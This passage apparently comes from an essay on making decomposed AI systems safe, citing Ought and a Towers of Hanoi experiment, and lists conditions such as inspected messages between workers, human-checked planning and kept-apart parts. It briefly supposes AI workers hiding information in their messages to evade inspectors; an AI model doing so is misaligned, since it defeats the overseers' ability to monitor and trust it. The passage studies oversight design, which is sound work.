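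Outputs that are harmless individually can also combine into something harmful, so somebody needs to judge the combined result as well as each piece.

### What would have to be true

Safety would carry over from the pieces to the whole more reliably if all of these conditions held:

- A person does the planning, or somebody checks the planner's choices as carefully as the workers' answers.
- Workers can communicate only through messages that somebody inspects, and can't hide anything important in them.
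- Somebody who knows what the work is for judges the combined result before anyone uses it.
- Training rewards each step for what an overseer can foresee, including an honest report of failure.
- No single step can do serious harm before somebody checks it.
- Developers keep the parts separate even when merging them would give better results.

The Towers of Hanoi experiment met most of these conditions easily, and nobody could do much harm with a list of moves anyway. A formal proof is nearly as favourable a case if people have checked that the statement being proved is the one they want.

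Some of the conditions conflict when the work is less well defined. Whoever inspects the messages for hidden meanings has to know what the workers shouldn't find out, and whoever judges the combined result has to know its purpose. If AI systems do this checking, some parts of the system will be capable and well informed, so people will need another reason to trust them.

Competition makes it harder to keep the parts separate. Ought hoped that a well-divided system could protect itself by having one part check proposed changes and reject any that made the other parts' roles less distinct. But Ought acknowledged that this protects only individual systems and requires a fairly clear line between parts that have their own role and parts that don't. It wouldn't stop another company from building an undivided system that worked better. A developer who accepted slightly lower accuracy for safety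 might be much less willing to lose a discovery.
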